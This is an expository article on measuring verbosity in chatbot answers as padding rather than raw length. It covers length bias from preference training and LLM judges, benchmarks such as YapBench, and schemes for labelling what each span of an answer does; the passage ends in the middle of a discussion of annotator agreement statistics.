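# Measuring verbosity as padding rather than token count in language-model outputs

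## Why a token count cannot separate padding from content

Padding in a language model's output is text that could be removed without taking away anything the reader needs, whether a claim the question calls for, a useful qualification or help in understanding. Language-model chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often produce it. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) lists some familiar forms, which include restatements of the question, generic caveats and openers such as "Great question!" Padding takes users time to read, and customers who buy model output by volume pay for the extra text. OpenAI (2025) gives both reasons in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, for telling them to avoid "uninformative or redundant text".

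Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Providers set prices and output limits in tokens, so an answer usually comes with a token count. Like word and character counts, a token count measures raw length. Models split text into tokens differently, so the same sentence can have different token counts, and Borisov and colleagues count characters to avoid this. The larger problem with using any of these counts to measure padding is that raw length doesn't depend on what the words mean.

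### Four answers about an egg

Suppose a cook asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk and what to do afterwards. A claim here is a statement that a reader can check on its own, and a required claim is one that the question calls for. This question has three required claims: boil the egg for 10 minutes, cool it in cold water, and leave it there for 5 minutes. Here are four possible answers.

- **Answer P:** "Great question! Boiling an egg can depend on many factors. Generally speaking, boil it for 10 minutes, then cool it in cold water for 5. So, to sum up, 10 minutes of boiling followed by cooling should work well."
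- **Answer D:** "Boil it for 10 minutes, then cool it in cold water for 5."
- **Answer T:** "Boil it for 10 minutes."
- **Answer C:** "Great question! Boiling an egg can depend on many factors. Generally speaking, boil"

We can describe the answers by their coverage and density. Coverage is the share of claims on a fixed list that an answer conveys. Here, the list contains the three required claims. Density is the number of distinct relevant claims per word.

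| Answer | Words | Required claims conveyed | Coverage | Density (claims per word) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 39 | 3 | 100% | 0.08 |
| D | 13 | 3 | 100% | 0.23 |
| T | 5 | 1 | 33% | 0.20 |
| C | 13 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

P is three times as long as D but gives the cook no more information. The 26 extra words are a greeting, a remark that many factors matter (without naming any), the phrase "Generally speaking", and a 14-word recap. The recap is redundancy, meaning text that repeats information from earlier in the same answer. D can serve here as a minimal sufficient answer, Borisov and colleagues' term for the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and complete enough for the question.

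C has exactly as many words as D but is useless. It is just the first 13 words of P. This makes it a cut-off answer, one that stops before finishing its sentence, list or code block. A hard limit on output tokens can produce answers like this. T ends properly but leaves out two required claims, which makes it a thinned answer. Its density is close to D's, so detecting the missing cooling instructions would take a measure of coverage, not density alone.

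Suppose a developer tries to make a chatbot less wordy, and the average length of its answers drops by two thirds. If the old answers resembled P, the new ones could resemble either D or C, and the length statistics would be the same. Telling the two apart requires measuring content as well as length. The length-coverage gap does this by comparing how much of the length remains with how much of the content remains.

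### How preference training came to favour long answers

Much of the concern about padding comes from the way developers train chatbots. After a model has learned to predict text and imitate example answers, it usually goes through preference training. Human annotators, or some substitute for them, pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores an answer to a given prompt. In the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, an answer with score *a* beats an answer with score *b* with probability e^a / (e^a + e^b), so an answer with a one-point lead wins about 73% of the time. Developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. When humans make the choices, this process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

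That formula does not include length. But if longer answers win more than half of the comparisons, a reward model can improve its predictions by giving points for length, and the chatbot can then score higher by writing more. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the benefit of preference training came from this effect. The study trained models of the Llama-7B family on three preference datasets: WebGPT, with human judgements of long answers to open questions; Stack, with upvotes on technical questions; and RLCD, with machine-generated preferences about dialogue. Average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

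Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the rise in scores after training depended on length. They sorted the answers into buckets 20 tokens wide, so that length hardly varied within a bucket, and compared scores before and after training in each one. On WebGPT, the average score rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length. By this method, features other than length accounted for 2% of the gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is the least reliable because few answers from the trained model were as short as those from the original, which left little to compare. In a second WebGPT run with a stronger penalty on drift from the original model, the share was still only 15%.

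In the next experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a rule, 1 − |length/*L* − 1|, that rewarded answers only for coming close to a target length *L*. Models trained on this rule beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD, while models trained on the real reward model won 58% and 63%. Language models judged these comparisons in place of human annotators, and the researchers caution that such judges may also be biased towards long answers.

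The study measured length rather than padding, and some of its results fit poorly with the idea that preference training taught chatbots to pad. When the researchers drew eight answers from the starting model on WebGPT and kept the longest, the selected answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons. The model trained purely on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%, so training on length had changed what the answers said as well as how long they were. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty on drift ruled out mere repetition and pushed the model towards fuller description, and they accept that longer output may be more informative.

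The Stack results are better evidence that some of the length was dispensable. Singhal and colleagues removed examples from the preference data until longer answers no longer had an advantage, then repeated the training. The new model averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the 203 it had started from, and beat the normally trained model in 57% of comparisons. The same method failed on WebGPT, where the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Neither result shows how many of the 130 tokens that training added to a typical WebGPT answer were padding, because someone would have to read them to find out.

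### When a longer answer deserves to win

Developers now often compare answers with an LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate answers or choose between them. Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a judge's tendency to favour longer answers regardless of their content. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes a direct test for it, which is to lengthen an answer without adding information and see which version the judge picks. This test isolates padding better than ordinary comparisons do, although the survey notes that the rewrite may also change the answer's fluency or style.

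*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judge models from 2024 and 2025 on 50 pairs of answers in which one version was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added nothing of substance, so a fair judge would call a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was near zero at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter version at −0.12, though with 50 pairs that is a margin of only six verdicts. In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was a truncated copy of the longer, and all five judges correctly chose the complete answer between 88% and 100% of the time. A rule based only on length would treat both sets of pairs alike, although the extra text is padding in the first and content in the second.

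A much larger study seems to contradict Soumik's. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including leading models of April 2026, and found a correlation below 0.011 between length difference and verdict for every judge. Llama 3.3-70B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the three that favoured padded answers in Soumik's test, were among them. Different methods could explain the conflict. Norman and colleagues used a single set of judging instructions and ordinary pairs from MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot questions, where two answers differ in accuracy and content as well as length. Soumik held the content fixed and varied the wording. A judge could reward padding whenever nothing else separates two answers and still show a near-zero correlation over ordinary pairs.

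Longer answers also tend to contain more information, which is a legitimate reason for judges to prefer them. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for concise, ordinary and detailed answers, and a GPT-4 judge ranked the detailed ones highest and the concise ones lowest. An ordinary answer pasted three times won less often than a single copy, and answers stuffed with broad, unrelated details also lost. Hu and colleagues conclude that length helps mainly because longer answers carry more information. Soumik's results suggest this conclusion has limits, because several later judges failed to penalise fluent padding, even though GPT-4 had penalised crude repetition.

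People may have good reason to prefer longer answers. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a way to remove length bias, acknowledges that readers often rate thorough explanations above brief, vague ones, and sometimes ask for detail outright. Scoring against a checklist also favors longer answers. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports an experiment in which two models answered the same clinical questions under requests for concise, default or detailed replies. The median answer from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, grew from about 506 characters to about 1,905, and scores rose with length for both models, since a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion.

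Penalising all length can mark down correct and informative answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on correct solutions to school mathematics problems. Each solution came in two versions, averaging 171 and 477 words, and was paired with a wrong solution of about 184 words. An unbiased reward model would pick the correct solution equally often in both versions. An older model picked it more often when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove a bias towards verbosity, picked it less often when it was long, and sometimes scored a wrong answer above a correct but wordy one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that reducing length uniformly can remove informative content, and cites earlier work in which two such corrections more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators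 favoured the longer answer. The same caution applies to length-controlled win rates, which adjust a judge's verdicts for length.

### Padding depends on the question and the reader

Whether a 477-word solution to a school problem contains padding depends on who asked for it. A parent checking homework wants only the final number, while a pupil who is stuck may need every step.

In one example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a user asks for the capital of France, and the model should reply that Paris is the capital. The Model Spec marks as a violation a 35-word reply that places France in Western Europe, praises its food and art, and mentions Paris at the end. Every statement in that reply would be relevant if the user had asked for a short introduction to the country. A reply can also be too short. The Model Spec rejects an estimate of the number of piano tuners in Chicago that comes without its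 reasoning. In another example, a user who has just received installation instructions asks a follow-up question, and the model repeats the instructions. The repeated instructions are padding, although nearly the same words were content in the first reply.

The same is true of the egg answers. If the cook had asked only the first half of the question, how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk, the answer would need only one claim. T would then have full coverage and be the best of the four answers, while the last eight words of D, about cooling, would be an extra that the cook may or may not want. What counts as padding also depends on the cook. A sentence explaining that eggs take longer to boil at high altitude is a useful qualification for a cook in the mountains but padding for one at sea level.

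This rules out any measure that uses only the text. Such a measure gives D the same score for both questions, but the amount of padding in D depends on the question, so the score must be wrong for at least one of them. Borisov and colleagues describe verbosity as "inherently relative to task sufficiency".

Some padding, such as P's recap, is visible without the question. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2024) defines a verbose response as one that could express the same meaning in fewer tokens, which a reader could often check from the response alone. But this definition does not cover padding made up of facts the user didn't ask for. Shortening the long reply about France to "Paris" would remove most of its meaning, but nothing the user had requested. The definition also does not identify short replies that omit the answer. In one of the paper's examples, a model was asked about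 the size of a dataset, for which the correct answer is 3029, and replied, "It is very large." Almost nothing could be cut from that reply, and only someone who knows the question can see that the number is missing.

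## Measuring length beyond a minimal sufficient answer

One way to bring the question into the measurement is to write a minimal sufficient answer to it and count only the length beyond that. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose questions for which a short answer is enough.
2. Write a minimal answer to each one and have reviewers agree on it.
3. Collect a model's answers and subtract the length of the minimal answer from the length of each one.
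4. Combine the differences into one score for the model.

With D as the minimal answer to the egg question, the padded answer P has 26 excess words. The thinned answer T and the cut-off answer C have none, but both omit some of the instructions. Excess length is therefore a fair measure of padding only among complete answers.

### How YapBench defines a minimal answer

YapBench, a benchmark that Borisov and colleagues published in January 2026, follows this procedure with 304 English prompts of three kinds.

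| Kind of prompt | Number | Example | Minimal answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear or nearly empty message | 60 | "..." | "Could you clarify your question?" |
| Factual question with one short answer | 126 | "Who wrote 1984?" | "George Orwell" |
| Request for one line of code or one command | 118 | "Count lines in file.txt using wc" | "wc -l file.txt" |

Each prompt in the benchmark has to make sense without earlier conversation and ask for one thing. Its minimal answer has to be so short that removing any token would make it wrong or unclear. When several short answers would do, the writers pick the most common one. Reviewers then shorten each draft answer as far as they can, and rewrite or drop prompts when they keep disagreeing about what is sufficient. Dropping the disputed prompts makes the comparison fairer but also limits the benchmark to very simple requests.

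The paper gives no figure for how often reviewers agreed, and some of its minimal answers aren't minimal. It gives the freezing point of water in Celsius as "0°C" in one example and "0" in another. The question already specifies Celsius, so the paper's own rule requires leaving out the unit. The paper also lists both "Please rephrase." and "Could you clarify your question?" as minimal replies to an unclear message. The second is twice as long, a difference of 16 characters, and the best model's median excess on unclear messages was only 18 characters.

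### From excess characters to a model's score

The score for a single answer, called the YapScore, is

YapScore = max(0, *L* − *B*),

where *L* is the length of the model's answer in characters and *B* is the length of the minimal answer. Borisov and colleagues leave out formatting symbols, and also the model's reasoning where the provider reports it separately from the final answer.

If a model answers the question about *1984* with "George Orwell wrote 1984.", the YapScore is 12, because the sentence has 25 characters and "George Orwell" has 13. Few readers would call that sentence padded. Other plain sentences score higher, such as "The capital of France is Paris.", which is 26 characters longer than "Paris", and "The largest planet in our solar system is Jupiter.", which is 43 characters longer than "Jupiter". A score of about 40 on a factual question may therefore mean only that the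 model writes in full sentences.

Subtracting the minimal answer's length has an advantage over dividing by it when the minimal answer is tiny. One of the paper's examples is a 147-character reply about the freezing point, which adds the Fahrenheit figure and a note on impurities. It is 49 times as long as "0°C" but 147 times as long as "0", so a ratio would triple if the minimal answer were "0" instead of "0°C". The YapScore hardly changes, from 144 to 146. The choice matters more for short replies. The reply "0°C" gets a perfect score of 0 if the minimal answer is "0°C", but a 2 if it is "0".

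Borisov and colleagues calculate a model's YapIndex by taking its median YapScore for each kind of prompt and averaging the three medians. This gives the 60 unclear messages as much weight as the 126 factual questions, although a developer could choose weights that match what users ask. Using medians stops a few enormous answers from dominating the index, but it can also hide long answers. A model that wrote 2,000 unnecessary characters in 40% of its answers could have the same median as one that never did, so the researchers recommend looking at high percentiles as well.

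The index also depends on which prompts are in the benchmark. To estimate this uncertainty, the researchers used a bootstrap, in which they randomly resampled the prompts of each kind, allowing repeats, and recalculated the index 1,000 times. They then took the range that held the middle 95% of the results. The "±" figures in their tables are half the width of that range. These figures don't include uncertainty about the minimal answers, which stayed fixed.

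A companion measure, YapTax, calculates the cost of the excess text by multiplying its token count by the model's token price. Models can rank very differently on YapTax than on YapIndex. GPT-4's excess text cost $1.39 per 1,000 prompts and Gemini 3 Pro's cost $1.20, although Gemini 3 Pro's YapIndex was more than four times as high.

### Results for 76 models

Borisov and colleagues tested 62 models, some both with and without a reasoning mode, for a total of 76 entries. They sent each prompt on its own, without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model). GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest ChatGPT model in the comparison, had the lowest YapIndex, at 22.7, and GLM-4.5 had the highest, at 1,427. The table shows the median excess characters for each kind of prompt for these two models and some in between.

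| Model | Unclear messages | Factual questions | One-line code | YapIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 ± 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 ± 28.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 27 | 263 | 4 | 98 ± 11 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 ± 22.8 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 54.5 | 41.5 | 219.5 | 105.2 ± 10.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226 ± 63.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 ± 487.2 |

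The four models with an index near 100 are too close to rank, but they behaved very differently. GPT-5 came closest of any model to the minimal answer on factual questions but wrote at length in reply to unclear messages. Grok 4.1 Fast did the opposite. GPT-4.1 nano wrote most of its excess around single lines of code. A developer trying to reduce padding would learn more from the three medians than from the index.

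Replies to unclear messages include some of the most obvious padding. When the whole message was "42", Gemini 3 Flash wrote about *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the atomic number of molybdenum, the baseball player Jackie Robinson and the angle of a rainbow before asking what the user meant. The evidence is weaker for factual questions, where a quarter of the 76 entries had a median excess of 50 characters or less, which could be a single plain sentence.

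Turning on reasoning had no consistent effect on the length of the visible answer. DeepSeek V3.2's index fell from 426 to 215, while Qwen Plus's rose from 267 to 800.

Newer models had slightly higher scores on average. Among the 57 models with a known release date, the correlation between date and YapIndex was 0.21, so a straight-line trend would account for only about 4% of the variation. If there were no trend, a sample of this size would show a correlation at least this strong about 12% of the time. This is weak evidence that chatbots are becoming wordier. Several capable models stayed close to the minimal answer on at least one kind of prompt, which suggests that chatbots needn't be wordy. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, came out in late 2025 and are about a year behind the models of late 2026. The researchers also run an online leaderboard for newer releases.

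Borisov and colleagues did not check whether answers were correct, because almost any chatbot can answer the factual and coding prompts. But a weak model could gain from this omission. When asked for the capital of Australia, a model that wrongly answered "Sydney" would score a perfect 0, while one that answered "Canberra is the capital of Australia." would score 29. A simple remedy is to discard wrong answers before comparing lengths, and to report how many were discarded for each model.

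The YapScore also counts extra characters equally, whether they help or mislead the reader. Asked for the largest desert, Gemini 3 Pro named Antarctica and explained that scientists define deserts by low precipitation, not heat. The paper presents this reply as an example of excessive length. Without the explanation, though, a reader who expected the Sahara might think the model had made a mistake, so at least one of the extra sentences seems useful. Grok 4.1 Fast, asked for the smallest planet, correctly named Mercury but added the false claim that Pluto has a larger diameter, which contradicts the figures in the same reply.

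### Wordy answers to requests for brevity

YapBench prompts don't usually tell the model to be brief, so a long answer could reflect a different interpretation of the request. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, a 2024 preprint, Zhang and colleagues ruled out that explanation by telling 14 models to answer as concisely as possible, with a single phrase if they could. They chose questions whose reference answers had at most three tokens, drawn from five datasets including Qasper, about research papers, and NarrativeQA, about books and film scripts. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

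Applying the preprint's definition of verbosity directly would require trying to shorten every answer without losing meaning. Instead, the researchers flagged any answer with more than three tokens. They call the behaviour verbosity compensation because they compare it to how people hesitate and talk around a question when they are unsure.

All 14 models exceeded the limit on some questions in every dataset. Llama 3-70B had the lowest average rate, at 13.6%. The 50.4% rate given for GPT-4 in the abstract is GPT-4o's rate on NarrativeQA alone, and its average over the five datasets was 29.4%. The answers were still very short. On the 500 NarrativeQA questions, GPT-4o wrote 327 tokens beyond the limit in total, or about 1.3 tokens (roughly one word) for each flagged answer.

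Zhang and colleagues then read flagged answers from six pairings of a model with a dataset and sorted them into five types.

| Type | Model's answer | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "It is very large" | 3029 |
| Repeating the question | "Pistacia has more species" | Dracula |
| Listing several answers | "Pig, donkey, rabbit" | Bunny costumes |
| Extra detail | "Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds" | Jakeem Grant |
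| Extra formatting | "Disappearances folklore", in quotation marks | alleged phenomena |

The five types describe only long answers that missed at least part of the reference answer. The mix of types varied widely. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash mostly repeated the question on one dataset and most often listed several answers on another.

The examples show that the three-token rule matches the definition poorly. "It is very large" breaks the limit by one word, but its main fault is vagueness, and cutting it to "Very large" would satisfy the rule without helping the reader. "Pig, donkey, rabbit" has only three words and seems to break the limit because the commas count as tokens. It is a list of wrong guesses, but deleting any of them would change its meaning, so it isn't verbose by the definition either. The rule also misses some answers that are verbose by the definition. The preprint presents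 "34,432 users" as a concise answer to a question about how many people were in a sample, although "34,432" would be enough.

### Are wordy answers less accurate?

The flagged answers were usually less accurate. Zhang and colleagues measured recall, the share of the reference answer's tokens that appear in the model's answer. Recall favours long answers because they have more chances to include the right words. Even so, Llama 3-70B's recall on Qasper was 27.61 points lower for flagged answers than for the rest. This was the largest gap in the study, but it is based on only about 70 flagged answers. The average gap over all 14 models was 20.3 points on Qasper and 12.1 points over the five datasets. Flagged answers did better in a few cases, such as Gemini 1.5 Flash on NarrativeQA, where their recall was 9.4 points higher.

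These gaps don't show that the extra words made the answers worse. Each comparison is between a model's long answers to some questions and its short answers to others, and hard questions may lead to answers that are both longer and less accurate. When the researchers pooled the answers of all 14 models, partly to address this problem, the gap on Qasper was 16.2 points. In another test, they cut Llama 3-8B's flagged answers on Qasper to the first four tokens. Recall fell only from 44.9% to 43.1%, so the later tokens rarely supplied an answer that the first four lacked.

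The preprint attributes the extra words to uncertainty. For open models, the researchers measured uncertainty with perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to the words it writes. For a closed model, they measured how much repeated answers to the same question differed. Uncertainty rose with answer length in all four models they examined, increasing sharply at around three tokens.

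Two questions put to Llama 3-8B suggest how this might happen. For the sample of 34,432 people, the model gave "34" a 98% probability as its first token. For a question about average sentence length, whose correct answer was 15.5, it gave "Average" 48% and "15" only 18%, and then wrote "Average sentence length: 16.5 words". Zhang and colleagues suggest that when no informative token stands out, a model starts with a safe word, which commits it to a longer phrase. They illustrate this with only a handful of examples. The correlation with length is better supported, though it could also arise because difficult questions take more words to answer.

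The researchers also used the rule to reduce verbosity by replacing a weaker model's flagged answers with answers from a stronger one. On Qasper, the rule flagged 63.8% of Mistral-7B's answers and 31.8% of GPT-4o's, but only 16.6% after GPT-4o's answers replaced Mistral-7B's flagged ones. Some of this drop was inevitable because the researchers used the same rule to select answers for replacement and to score the result, so the final answer to a question could count as verbose only if both models had exceeded three tokens on it.

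The published version of *Demystify Verbosity Compensation Behavior of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2025) changed both the definition of verbosity and the test for it. An answer is now verbose if it contains redundant tokens compared with the reference answer, as judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model's judgments matched human labels on 93 of 100 answers. With the new test, Llama 3-70B's gap on Qasper shrank to 24.1 points, and the average gap over all models and datasets fell from 12.1 to 8.6. Wordiness was still linked to error, but the size of the link depended on the test. The published verbosity rates match the preprint's to two decimal places, so they probably still come from the three-token rule.

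### Questions that need longer answers

Both benchmarks avoid questions that call for an explanation. Borisov and colleagues plan to add tasks such as teaching and step-by-step instructions, to check that their benchmark doesn't reward answers for being too short. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to judge whether a long piece of reasoning is verbose. Subtracting the length of a minimal sufficient answer still works on such questions, but the result is harder to interpret.

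*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to questions about British public services. A language model wrote the reference answers from government web pages, and they average about 500 characters. The benchmark counts claims instead of characters and subtracts the number in the reference answer from the number in the model's answer. Eleven models averaged between 5 and 17 more claims than the reference. Unlike the YapScore, the difference can be negative, which the researchers treat as a sign of missing information. But a positive difference doesn't rule out missing information, because an answer that left out three required claims and added eight others would score +5.

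The researchers then showed each model three examples of questions with suitable answers. Six of the models made fewer extra claims as a result, but five of these six also scored lower on agreement with the reference answer, though often only slightly. Llama 3.3-70B, for example, went from 6.7 extra claims to 5.7, and its score fell from 0.847 to 0.840. If these five models had removed only padding, their scores would not have fallen.

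*Legal Research Bench* (2026) contains 413 legal research questions written by practising attorneys, with reference answers that average 536 words. A grader checks each model's answer against a list of criteria, and the answer passes only if it meets all of them.

| Model | Average words | Words beyond the reference average | Answers that met every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | about 350 | 0 | 12.6% |
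| GPT-5.5 | about 990 | about 450 | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 2,320 | about 1,780 | 38.5% |

Ranked by excess length, GPT-5.4-mini would be the best of the three, although it passed the fewest questions. Across all 13 models in the study, those that wrote longer answers tended to have higher pass rates (rank correlation of about 0.7). But Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote more than twice as much as GPT-5.5 without doing any better, so length alone doesn't explain accuracy.

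The researchers read a public sample of the answers and concluded that most of the extra length added little of substance. The models used section headings, worked through undisputed legal requirements, and recited background the question didn't call for. The attorneys stated only the legal conclusion and the main authorities for it. Some of the models' extra text may still be useful, for instance to a junior colleague checking each requirement.

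## Labelling what each part of an answer does

The researchers who built the legal benchmark had to read the answers to learn what the extra words were for. Annotators can do this systematically. They divide an answer into spans, which are continuous runs of words, and label each span with its function, such as answering the question or repeating an earlier point. They then decide which functions count as padding and calculate

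padding share = words in padding spans / all words in the answer.

The egg answer P divides into four spans.

| Span | Function | Words |
|---|---|---|
| "Great question!" | Conversational | 2 |
| "Boiling an egg can depend on many factors. Generally speaking," | Hedging | 10 |
| "boil it for 10 minutes, then cool it in cold water for 5." | Answer | 13 |
| "So, to sum up, 10 minutes of boiling followed by cooling should work well." | Redundant | 14 |

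If everything except the answer is padding, P's padding share is 26/39, or 67%. The hedging counts as padding here because it names no factor the cook could act on. A developer can also use the labels to decide what to cut first. Removing the recap would save more words than removing the greeting and the hedging together.

Like excess length, the padding share doesn't reveal missing content. It is zero for both the complete answer D and the thinned answer T.

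The measured share of padding also depends on how a developer combines several answers. Suppose one answer has 10 words and no padding, and another has 990 words and is all padding. Averaging the two padding shares gives 50%, but pooling the words gives 99%. The pooled figure is the share of padding in all the text that users have to read and pay for, whereas the average describes a typical answer.

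### Six functions of text

In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) developed a six-category labelling scheme after inspecting 300 model answers. They wanted to reduce models' energy use, which rises with output length. Two of the researchers then labelled another 500 answers, sampled evenly from ten models and five sets of mostly factual questions.

| Category | Example from the paper | Share of text |
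|---|---|---|
| Minimal answer | "Paris", when asked for the capital of France | about 42% |
| Additional helpful information | "It is a center of art and culture" | about 21% |
| Irrelevant information | A remark about American recipes, when asked who discovered America | about 18% |
| Reasoning or explanation | The steps for adding 2 and 2 | about 11.5% |
| Conversational text | "I hope that helps!" | about 5.2% |
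| Redundant information | A closing sentence that rephrases the answer | about 2% (the remainder) |

The padding share depends heavily on which of these categories count as padding. Irrelevant, conversational and redundant text together make up about a quarter of the total. Including additional information brings the figure to nearly half, and also including explanations brings it to 58%. The choice also affects the egg answer. The scheme has no category for hedging, so an annotator might label the eight-word sentence about "many factors" as additional information. If additional information doesn't count as padding, P's padding share falls from 67% to 46%.

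Both annotators labelled the first 50 answers, and their average F-measure over the categories was 0.764, where 1 would mean identical labels. An F-measure treats one annotator's spans as correct, then combines the proportion of the other annotator's labelled text that matches those spans with the proportion of those spans that the other annotator found. The agreement was reasonable, but only one person labelled each of the remaining 450 answers. The annotators disagreed most about redundant text, especially where a passage mixed parts of the answer with new details and repetition. A recap at the end of an answer, like P's, is easier to label.

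The labelling proved difficult to automate. Poddar and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, a detailed description of the categories, but its labels reached an average F1 score of only 0.391. It had trouble distinguishing redundant text from irrelevant text and from reasoning.

The shares are out of date. The models were released in 2023 and 2024, and most were small open ones such as Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Phi-3. Much of the irrelevant text came from the Phi-3 models, which often failed to stop. On questions about tweets, where the reference answers averaged 4 tokens, Phi-3-mini averaged 1,672, not far below the experiment's limit of 2,000. The paper reproduces one answer that starts with a time-zone conversion and ends with a discussion of Halloween and the cold weather. Current chatbots rarely ramble like this, so 18% is probably too high for them.

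Another reason the figure for redundant text may be too low is that the researchers used a repetition penalty, a setting that makes a model less likely to choose tokens it has already used. They wanted to prevent repetitive output, but repetition is one of the things the labels are supposed to measure. When a model failed to stop, the penalty may also have pushed it towards new subjects, so that it wrote irrelevant text instead of redundant text.

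Poddar and colleagues found that older models such as GPT-3.5 gave a larger share of minimal answers, while newer ones such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 added more information and explanation. Models from the same family had similar mixes of categories regardless of size, which suggests that training mattered more than size.

### Why shorter answers scored better

The labels also helped explain why truncating answers works badly. In about 19% of the labelled answers, the minimal answer didn't come first, usually because the model opened with conversational text. Truncating answer P gave answer C, which contains only one word of the instructions.

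Poddar and colleagues had more success with prompts. On average, adding "Answer briefly" reduced length by about 38%, and "Only provide the minimal answer" reduced it by about 60%, with a maximum of 88%. The researchers report that the shorter answers were generally as good as the originals or better, but they measured quality with ROUGE-L, a score that favours short answers when the reference is short.

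ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and a reference answer, with gaps allowed. Dividing the length of this sequence by the length of the answer gives precision, and dividing it by the length of the reference gives recall. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × matching words / (words in answer + words in reference).

Extra words in an answer increase the denominator even when they are accurate and useful. These are the scores for three of the egg answers, with D as the reference.

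| Answer | Matching words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (complete, no padding) | 13 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| P (complete, padded) | 13 | 33% | 100% | 0.50 |
| T (thinned) | 5 | 100% | 38% | 0.56 |

T scores higher than P, so a prompt that turned P into T would appear to improve quality.

Required claims may also have disappeared in the experiment by Poddar and colleagues. When they asked Gemma-2-9B for only the minimal answer, its precision rose from 21.3 to 55.9 and its F1 score from 25.2 to 39.4, but its recall fell from 57.0 to 36.6. They describe the loss of recall as marginal, which is fair for some models, such as Vicuna-13B, whose recall fell from 47.9 to 45.0. Gemma-2-9B, however, lost more than a third of its recall. Lower recall doesn't prove that required claims disappeared, because a long answer can score higher by matching common words like "the" by chance.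 Someone would have to check the claims to find out.

The researchers also labelled some of the new answers, which tests more directly whether the prompts removed padding. With the minimal-answer prompt, almost all of Gemma-2-9B's text was labelled minimal answer, but the scheme doesn't check whether a minimal answer is complete or correct. The researchers noticed that when they told Gemma-2-9B to leave out conversational text, it sometimes left out explanations and useful details too.

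### Do annotators find the same padding?

Poddar and colleagues' two annotators had designed the scheme themselves, so other people might agree less. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, hired professional copy editors for a related task. "Slop" is a popular term for low-quality text of the kind that AI often produces. The researchers asked 19 people with expertise in fields such as writing, linguistics and language technology to define it, and condensed their replies into seven labels:

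- **Information utility:** density and relevance
- **Information quality:** factuality and bias
- **Style quality:** structure (which includes repetition), coherence and tone

Annotators use the density label for text with many words and little information. The density, relevance and structure labels overlap with padding, while the other labels mostly cover different faults. For example, a false claim is slop but not necessarily padding.

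Three editors, each with at least 15 years' experience, labelled news articles and short answers to search queries. Some of the articles were by human journalists and some by language models. The editors discussed the labelling guide beforehand, and all three labelled the same 45 articles and 10 answers so that the researchers could measure their agreement.

For low density, one measure of agreement, Gwet's AC1, was 0.55, while another, Cohen's kappa, was only 0.17. Both have the form

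(*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*),

where *A* is the share of texts on which two annotators agree and *C* is the share on which they would agree by chance. They differ in how they estimate *C*. Suppose that one annotator applies a label to a share *p* of the texts and the other to a share *q*. As *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* explains, kappa uses *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), the agreement expected if each annotator applied the label at random at their usual rate. AC1 uses 2*m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the average of *p* and *q*. When a label is rare, kappa's estimate of chance agreement is close to 1 and AC1's is close to 0.

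Two of the editors had a kappa of 0.37 and an AC1 of 0.94 for low density. These figures would result if both editors marked one of 55 texts as low density, one editor marked two more, the other marked a different one, and neither marked the remaining 51.

| Measure | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 94.5% | 91.3% | 0.37 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 94.5% | 8.7% | 0.94 |

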